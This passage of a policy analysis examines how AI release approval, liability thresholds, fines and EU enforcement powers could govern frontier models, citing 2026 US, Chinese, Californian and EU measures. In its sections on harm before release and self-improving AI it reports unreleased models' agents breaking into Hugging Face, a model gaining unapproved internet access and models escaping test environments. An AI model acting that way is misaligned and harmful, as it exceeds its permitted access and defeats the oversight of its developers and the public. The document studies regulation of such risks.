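The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a permit before publication. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code abroad, because programmers use such code to express ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

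Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. People read what a model writes, though they don't read its weights to learn someone's opinion. In May 2025, the judge in the *Garcia* chatbot case declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as speech. An approval rule has a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge if it regulates what a model can do, such as break into a network, and not the opinions in its output.

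If the courts treated release as speech, they might also reject the rule that silence means refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It said that such a board must act quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and prove its case there. In case the courts reject the rule, an AI law could include a fallback that requires the authority to ask a judge for a temporary order before its deadline expires.

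Congress also has to write the standard clearly. In 2024, federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance. A president would therefore struggle to create a general licensing system by executive order. Congress could let private auditors supply evidence, but letting them make the final decision would be risky because the Constitution limits how much regulatory power the government can hand to private parties.

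### Capture and favour to incumbents

An authority can gradually start to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. It depends on them for information, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Several people who wrote the 2023 licensing proposal worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although they did not speak for their employers. Those companies could afford a licence more easily than a new rival could, though these ties don't make the proposal wrong.

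Drug regulation can protect early entrants even when nobody has captured the agency, as Carpenter argued in earlier work on the FDA. Officials are under pressure to approve the first treatment for a disease quickly because patients have no alternative. That pressure is weaker for the next company's drug.

The cost of testing also favours large developers. With the 95% test, about 88% of models pass, so the $1 billion cost is worth paying only if the release would earn more than about $1.13 billion. A start-up whose model would earn $0.8 billion would have to abandon the release, even if its model were safer than those already on sale.

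Generic drug makers avoid much of this cost because they can rely on the original company's trials. A similar rule for AI could let a developer rely on published tests of a stronger model if it could show that its model had no extra dangerous abilities. A government could also pay for part of the test. To reduce capture, it could charge the same fee whether or not it approves a model, publish the reasons for each decision, and make officials wait before taking a job with a developer. Keeping developers liable for harm from approved models would also limit the damage from capture.

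One objection to strict approval is that it would drive development to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation, but it became stricter over time and did not pull American standards down. They think common international standards matter more for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous model released abroad can do harm everywhere.

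### What Washington tried in 2026

As of December 2026, Congress has not created an approval stage. The proposals differ most in whether the government could stop a release.

In September, Cruz was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican who leads the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rozen reports that the bill would have given developers a "duty of care" to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let developers challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

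Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the bill was the most likely route to a federal law in 2026, but that senators disagreed about how far it should go. By 29 September the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Cruz as saying that the committee could not work on the bill until after the November election.

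The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, which Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz had co-sponsored. Roll Call reports that it would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner used a procedure that any one senator can stop, and Cruz objected, saying the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner has promised to keep trying.

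Warner's July bill would not have let the government stop a release either. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls the bill "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". If the NSA found a serious danger, it could send the developer guidance, but the developer could still legally release the model.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would establish federal oversight of both AI development and release. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill relies on transparency reports, independent audits and an emergency power. An emergency power is useful against a danger that appears suddenly, but a developer could still release an untested model unless officials noticed the danger in time.

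Support for compulsory testing crosses party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes an "obligation to participate" in an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for compulsory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

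The White House chose a voluntary accord instead. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it on 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Roll Call quotes the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and its suggestion that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but said it left important questions open. The outside auditors that the companies promised to hire may well find dangers that the companies missed, but because the accord is voluntary, each company still decides what to do about them.

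| Federal measure in 2026 | Before release | Could the government stop a release? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer may give access up to 30 days before | No, participation is voluntary | In force |
| Warner's July bill | NSA receives the weights at least 21 days before | No | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports and independent audits | In an emergency | Not passed |
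| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Duty of care | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Talks stalled |
| Warner and Schatz bill | Board gets access at least 45 days before | Perhaps, by enforcing its standards | Cruz blocked it |
| White House accord | Voluntary safety steps | No | Six companies signed |

On 7 October, Cantwell published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Compulsory testing has a better chance of a vote in the new Congress, which her party will control.

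### China's approval regime

China has had an approval stage for public chatbots since August 2023. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if its service could shape public opinion. The measures call this a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. Companies that use a model only internally or for research are exempt.

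The 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* lists 31 risks. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy, theft of trade secrets and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. A regulator worried only about dangerous answers might omit the limit on refusing legitimate questions.

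Officials then put their own questions to the model. An employee of one Chinese company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. Even so, the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of that year. This is good evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI products before release without halting the industry.

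China's approval system is much weaker evidence that approval can prevent a catastrophe. Its tests mainly judge what a model says and don't measure how much it would help someone make a weapon or attack a network. In the United States, an authority that tested for political views would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The 90% pass mark would also be far too low for catastrophic dangers, because a model that gave useful help with a pathogen in one request out of ten could still pass.

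## Deciding which developers, models and stages the rule covers

Every liability or approval rule needs limits. China's approval regime, for example, exempts models that a company uses only internally. A badly chosen limit can leave out the most dangerous cases. Lawmakers have to decide which models to cover, whether the duties begin at release or earlier, and which of the companies that work on a model must meet them.

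### Counting operations

Lawmakers use the number of simple calculations, called operations, needed to train a model as a rough sign of danger, because more operations generally produce a more capable model and a developer can estimate the number before training starts. US state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, poses "systemic risk".

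These laws differ in which training they count. California adds up the computation used in the original training and any later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. A developer therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting training into stages. New York uses the same thresholds and some of the same definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, so it probably counts training the same way.

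The EU also counts the computing power a developer uses to generate training data. This matters because of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from examples written by a larger one. The smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's ability while its own training stays well below the threshold. An earlier version of New York's bill would have covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing to make.

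Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes later training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter noted in reply that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

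A single model above the threshold in California's law is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law requires the company to publish a safety report before release only for models above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore legally release most of its models without a report. It publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to.

The problem will get worse as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A threshold that was right when the law passed would soon be far too high.

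Cheaper computing also pushes more models over any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. These forecasts may be too high, since Kaplan also reports that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high. But the number of models over these thresholds is clearly growing, and Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

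Raising the training-compute threshold would keep the workload manageable but exempt models as dangerous as those the law once covered. A threshold that rises with the largest training run so far would have the same effects. Kumar and Manning expect that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest would apply to only about 15 models a year. But as the largest run grew, the rule could stop covering a model that can help someone make a pathogen, even though that model would be as dangerous as before.

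California cannot adjust its threshold quickly. Before passing the law, legislators removed the attorney general's power to change the definition by regulation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A new bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text. In October, David Sacks objected to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted with the same threshold, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His warning is a good argument against putting heavy duties on every model above 10^25, but not against requiring a light first check.

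### Other ways to draw the line

A threshold based on what a model can do tracks danger more closely than one based on computing power. For example, a law could cover any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, however little computing power went into it. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, so a developer could avoid the law by not testing its models.

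Developers routinely measure a model's pretraining loss, or how badly it predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. An obvious one is that a limit on loss alone would miss any dangerous ability a model gains from reinforcement learning.

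Revenue is easy to check, and a high revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. California raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in the legislature, and the law now applies to only a handful of companies, according to Brookings. Smaller frontier developers must still publish safety reports and report serious incidents, but they don't need a safety framework. A start-up could therefore raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model without a safety framework, because it had no revenue yet. It might also have few assets left to pay damages, so the revenue threshold can exempt the companies that liability deters least.

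Spending on AI research is a better measure of a company's size for this purpose. A spending threshold would cover the start-up and all of a large developer's models, including the efficient ones.

| Threshold | Can the developer know before training? | Main way to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes | Train more efficiently, or distil a larger model |
| Dangerous ability | No | Avoid testing |
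| Pretraining loss | Only roughly | Add abilities through later training |
| Revenue | Yes | Live on investors' money |
| Research spending | Yes | Divide the work among several companies |

Because each threshold has a different weakness, a law should combine them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating compute thresholds and using other measures alongside them. For example, a law could require a quick screening test for every model that is trained with more than 10^25 operations or comes from a developer with a large research budget. Only models that showed worrying abilities would need the full test.

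Suppose 300 models are above the threshold. Giving them all the $1 billion test from the worked example would cost $300 billion. If a $10 million screening test first cleared nine out of ten, the total would fall to $33 billion. The screening test should clear a model only if its risk is very likely below 0.25%, the level at which the full test becomes worth its cost.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model when hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face. An approval rule that applied only to release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not yet tried to release the model. Such a rule could make these accidents more common, since an authority that demands evidence about hacking abilities gives developers a reason to run dangerous tests more often.

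State officials said that the break-in fell short of the threshold for a mandatory report under California's existing law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In September, another internal OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*.

Suppose a quarter of the 2% risk in the worked example arises before release. Testing and internal use would then cause an expected $2.5 billion of harm per model, even if an authority stopped every flawed model from reaching the public. That is more than the $2 billion the release is worth.

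Current laws regulate internal use mainly by requiring documentation. California and New York make large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither state can order a developer to stop using a model because of what the developer reports. The EU's duties generally apply only when a company puts a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion might cover a model that only helps engineers build its successor.

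A rule that covers the whole life of a model should set security standards for dangerous tests and require an assessment before employees or other AI systems start using the model widely. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, considers security for training the least controversial of the current proposals. Security standards also avoid much of the delay, because a developer can build a secure test environment once and use it for many models.

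### AI that improves AI

Internal use is becoming more important because developers use their models to build better ones. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders currently can't see this work. If a developer built several generations of models internally before releasing one, a review at release would examine only the last.

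The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In November 2026, California's government published recommendations for requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for letting the state cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) links the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

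California legislators introduced two such bills on 7 December. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). It would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and developers would have to assess and address such risks before using a model internally or releasing it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

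SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would go further by letting the same office limit how much computing power a developer devotes to frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would adjust the limits every quarter, and the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving developers, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), so a sixth developer could fall outside the bill even if its model were just as dangerous.

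A drawback of limiting the share of computing power that goes to research is that companies with more chips can do more research. If the limit were 40%, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for research, while one with 100,000 could use only 40,000. Either could do more research by buying more chips. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but says he would not have endorsed something like SB 27 a year earlier, because he feared it might be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

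Lorica doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement could work without a clear definition. An engineer might ask an AI agent to tidy up training code, or let it run hundreds of experiments and choose the best result, and it is hard to say which of these tasks counts as self-improvement. A law could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating what a model is allowed to do. For example, it could require an assessment before any new model is allowed to start training runs or change the code of a larger system without a person approving each step.

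Another proposal would make developers offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for internal research. Lorica is unconvinced, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a developer's own research tools. The proposal would also expose the public first to a model that might be dangerous.

### When a duty on adapters backfires

Several companies may work on an AI product before it reaches a customer. For instance, a hospital's booking assistant might use a general model that a small software company has trained further for medical conversations. Governments often find it natural to regulate the software company, because a medical assistant and a spelling checker need different rules.

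Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make the product less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a general developer first brings the technology to safety level a, at a cost of a². An adapter then raises it to b, at a cost of (b − a)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so it earns revenue of b, which the two companies share.

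Suppose the two companies share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose the law requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The general developer can then stop spending on safety, because the adapter must provide all of it. The adapter still makes a tiny profit, so it complies. The product is slightly less safe than without the law, and the general developer earns more.

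With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A minimum just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, by a quarter. Below 0.375, the general developer would lose more revenue than it would save, so it keeps investing.

Requiring the adapter to meet a minimum safety level of 0.5 or more cannot backfire, because the product must then be at least as safe as it would have been without the rule. But the general developer then leaves so much of the safety work to the adapter that the adapter earns nothing. Placing duties on both companies works better.

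| Rule | Safety added by general developer | Safety of the product | General developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Adapter must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| General developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the last rule, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more. They could have agreed to do this without a law, but each would have been tempted to do less than it promised, because it pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half of the extra revenue. With the law, each company can rely on the other to do what it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

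Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak duty on the adapter will backfire under any split that gives both companies part of the revenue, not just an equal one. They also simulate a case with three adapters in which companies choose both how well their products perform and how safe they are. In the simulation, a duty on the adapters alone makes two of the three products less safe, while duties on all the companies avoid this.

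However, the model assumes that customers pay for safety. This is realistic for a medical assistant that could give bad advice, but much less so for an AI model that could help a stranger make a weapon. If nobody pays for protection against a catastrophe, the general developer may already spend little on it, so a weak duty on adapters can't reduce that spending much. The duty would still achieve little, because most adapters don't have the expertise or access to test for catastrophic dangers. Whether or not customers pay for safety, the general developer should have duties of its own.

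Lawmakers also need to decide how much an adapter must change a model to count as a developer. The European Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered adapters that used more than a set amount of computing power at a cost of over $10 million, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Neither test would cover someone who removed a model's safeguards for $200, so the original developer should have to test how easily others could do this.

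### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Criminals can adapt an open-weight model without a regulator learning who they are, so a duty on people who adapt models cannot be enforced against them. An emergency order to suspend the model also has no effect on the copies on their computers. The main duties therefore have to fall on the developer before it publishes the weights. California's law covers publication because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The EU exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

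Open-weight developers should not be exempt from the test, because publishing the weights is the only form of release that nobody can reverse. But many of these developers earn little from their models and could not afford a $1 billion test, even though researchers and small companies benefit greatly from free models. This is a good reason for the government to pay for part of the test or to accept evidence from similar models.

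Rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it covers a Chinese company that sells access to New Yorkers, as well as a New York company that sells only abroad. But a foreign company with no staff or property in New York could ignore a fine. A government could respond by blocking sales or by forbidding cloud companies to host the model, though neither would stop people from downloading published weights.

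A rule that covers only domestic releases also gives developers a reason to release elsewhere first. An American company waiting for approval at home could offer its model in another country, and someone there could use it to attack American computers the same day. The home country should therefore require any company that trains or runs its models within its borders to get approval before releasing them anywhere in the world. A company could move abroad to avoid this, but it would have to find new data centres and persuade its researchers to follow.

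The US government could also use export controls. A 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Framework, used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models needed controls, but the Trump administration withdrew it within months.

### Whether Congress should override the states

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced the bill. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements. SB 27's limits on research and AB 1's assessments before internal use would be obvious targets.

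There are good reasons for a single national rule. A catastrophe would cross state borders, the federal government knows more about foreign attackers than the states do, and developers already face different deadlines for reporting the same incident in California and New York. It is also odd for one state's legislature to decide how fast the country's AI industry may move.

But the three years would begin when the law passed, regardless of what the federal duties achieved in that time. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both California bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If Congress adopted weak duties and then failed to agree on stronger ones, the states could not fill the gap.

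States could presumably still regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical advice. A weak federal duty on developers combined with state duties on adapters would resemble the arrangement that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model. Congress could avoid this by overriding a state law only where the federal rule gives at least as much protection, or by letting the override lapse if federal testing requirements are not in force by a fixed date.

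### Whether strict coverage hands the lead to others

Opponents of strict rules argue that these rules would let foreign developers overtake American ones. If the most careful countries fall behind, the most powerful models will come from companies that those countries don't regulate. Lorica raises a similar concern about coordinated slowdowns, though he considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

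The stage a rule covers affects how much of its lead a country would lose. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A 45-day review before release delays each model by 45 days, but the delays don't accumulate, because researchers can keep working on the next model. A limit that slowed research by a fifth would reduce progress by about 2.4 months every year and use up the whole lead in two and a half years. A review before internal use falls in between, because it also delays the next model if developers need the current one to build it. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a strong argument against SB 27's limits on research, if other countries don't adopt similar ones, but a weak argument against testing before release.

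Becker replies, according to Newsweek, that a country cannot win the AI race by building AI that people can't understand or control. This is persuasive about developers losing control of their models, since the winner would suffer too, but less so about ordinary misuse, where a country might accept some extra risk to stay ahead. Foreign companies would also have to meet the same standards to sell in the United States, so the rules wouldn't give them an advantage with American customers.

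Another reply is that China has too little computing power to catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took two weeks in Tennessee would take about 29 weeks there. This compares only two data centres, but it suggests that American developers could spend a few weeks on testing without losing their lead.

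Anthropic's figures weaken this reply. If developers can build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a chip shortage is less of an obstacle to a rival that learns the same methods. The figures also make an international agreement harder to enforce. As backslashN points out, many proposals depend on monitoring the large groups of chips that dangerous models were supposed to need. Inspectors would have to watch many smaller data centres too.

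## Attaching penalties and powers that outweigh the gain from releasing

A law can cover the right developers, models and stages and still change nothing if breaking it pays. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker described lawbreaking as a calculation in which an offender weighs the gain against the likely punishment. Plenty of people don't think this way, but a large company with lawyers and accountants comes fairly close. A fine deters such a company only if

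size of the fine × chance of paying it > gain from breaking the rule.

### What a fine has to exceed

Suppose the law requires the $1 billion test from the worked example, and a developer that would pay no damages considers skipping it. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of what the developer would save, so it skips the test even if it is certain to be fined. If the fine is 3% of yearly revenue, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe $1.5 billion. That deters the developer only if its chance of having to pay is above two in three.

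The developer with $40 billion to lose is easier to deter. The test is already worth $0.64 billion to it, so it gains only $0.36 billion by skipping, and the same fine deters it if the chance of paying is above 24%. Liability for harm therefore makes fines more effective. A fine for a skipped test also mostly avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the developer can afford the fine and owes it whether or not a disaster happens.

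The same fine is much weaker when a developer is racing a rival or has a dangerous model that it cannot fix.

| Breach | Chance of a $1.5 billion fine needed to deter a developer that pays no damages | Chance needed to deter the developer with $40 billion to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the $1 billion test | 67% | 24% |
| Skips the test, which would also have cost it $1 billion in profit lost to a rival | No chance is enough | 91% |
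| Releases the unfixable model with a 2% risk, worth $2 billion | No chance is enough | 80% |

Delay weakens fines too. To a company that expects its investments to return 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine three years from now costs about as much as $1.13 billion today. This raises the chance of a fine needed to deter the first developer from skipping the test from 67% to 89%. However, a fine set as a percentage of turnover would grow if the company's turnover did.

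A lawmaker could set the fine by dividing the gain by the chance of detection. If officials catch one skipped test in four, the fine should be slightly more than $4 billion, or 8% of this developer's turnover. EU competition law already allows fines of up to 10%. Courts may consider such a fine disproportionate, because the few companies that officials catch pay for all those that escape.

### Four laws compared

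| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety report; large developers also follow a published framework | As in California, but large developers also file ownership details | As in New York |
| Can officials forbid release? | Yes, in some circumstances | No specific power | Only if a large developer hasn't filed or paid its fee | No specific power |
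| Who enforces | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial services regulator | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

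The Illinois dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which adds that victims themselves cannot sue under the Illinois law.

California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations before its fines matched the cost of the $1 billion test. New York or Illinois would have to prove 334. One careless release might break several duties, but it is unlikely to lead to hundreds of violations unless a court counts each day as a new one.

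A violation would cost a developer more than the fine. Customers and insurers would notice a public finding that the developer had broken a safety law, and a victim's lawyer could use it as evidence of carelessness. These effects may well matter more than a $1 million fine. But they arise only if the developer breaks a legal duty, and none of the three states requires developers to hold back a dangerous model.

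### The ban on unreasonable risk

California came close to enacting such a duty in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. Fines for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat could have reached 10% of that computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

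Wiener argued that the largest developers had already promised governments they would test their models, and that the bill would only hold them to that promise. OpenAI replied that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Some academics and open-source developers feared being held responsible for what other people did with their models.

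Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only large and expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic's figures on its efficient 2026 models suggest he was right about size, but that is a reason to cover more models rather than let developers release dangerous ones. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies on published safety frameworks and does not ban unsafe releases.

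New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The ban's supporters reasoned that a company shouldn't release a model when the evidence shows an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and presented the agreed version as a common standard with California. The March 2026 amendments deleted the ban. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, as Cooley reports, so a developer now risks $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for any later one.

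One argument for the change is that a common standard is easier for developers to follow. The American Enterprise Institute makes the broader argument that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Opponents of a ban can also fairly ask what "unreasonable" means. In the worked example, holding back an unfixable model is best for society once the risk exceeds 0.4%, but a developer with limited funds holds it back only above 5%. A jury could settle on almost any threshold in between, and developers could not know which in advance.

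The legislature could have dealt with the ban's vagueness by letting a regulator set the acceptable level of risk. Instead, it deleted the ban, which left a developer free to publish an honest report that its model is dangerous and then release the model. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, so one whose framework promises to hold such a model back may not release it. But a developer under pressure could weaken that promise and then release the model. In Illinois, for instance, it would have to publish a material change to its framework and the justification within 30 days.

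The original fines would not have deterred anyone from a $2 billion release. The ban had practical value because New York's attorney general could have asked a judge to order compliance. California's attorney general might still get an order under the state's unfair competition law, as the state is trying to do in its suit against OpenAI, but would first have to prove a breach of that law.

### What the EU can demand

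The AI Act doesn't explicitly ban risky releases either. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and mitigate the risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on.

The closest thing to a ban on release is in the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under Measure 4.2, developers base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Each developer writes its own criteria, so the measure is only as strict as the developer makes it. A developer that hasn't signed the code must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 in some other adequate way. A developer that signed and then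 ignored its own criteria would find it hard to show such compliance.

The Commission's powers increase in steps. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 then lets it request changes, restrictions, withdrawal or a recall. Oddly, the text lets it request risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but sets no such condition for a recall. A court might well infer one, since a recall is more drastic.

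In July 2026, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which explains how it will use these powers. Officials can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights. They can also make the developer switch off logging of their activity, which should stop the developer from learning the test questions. During consultation on the draft, CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection for the models. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft as a way to hold developers accountable.

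One power in the regulation could work like a release ban. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that would suffice if nobody rebutted it. This power is valuable, but a developer might challenge it. The Commission's task under the AI Act was to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a court could decide that an emergency ban goes further than that.

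Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a requested measure, refuses access to a model or gives incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is the same for each violation. If the developer with a $50 billion turnover pays no damages, it could therefore refuse to withdraw the model worth $2 billion, pay a single $1.5 billion fine and still be better off, unless the Commission fined it again.

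A start-up with little turnover risks a fine of at most €15 million, which isn't enough to make it buy an expensive test. The 3% of turnover is a maximum, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when it sets the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers the Commission gained on 2 August apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

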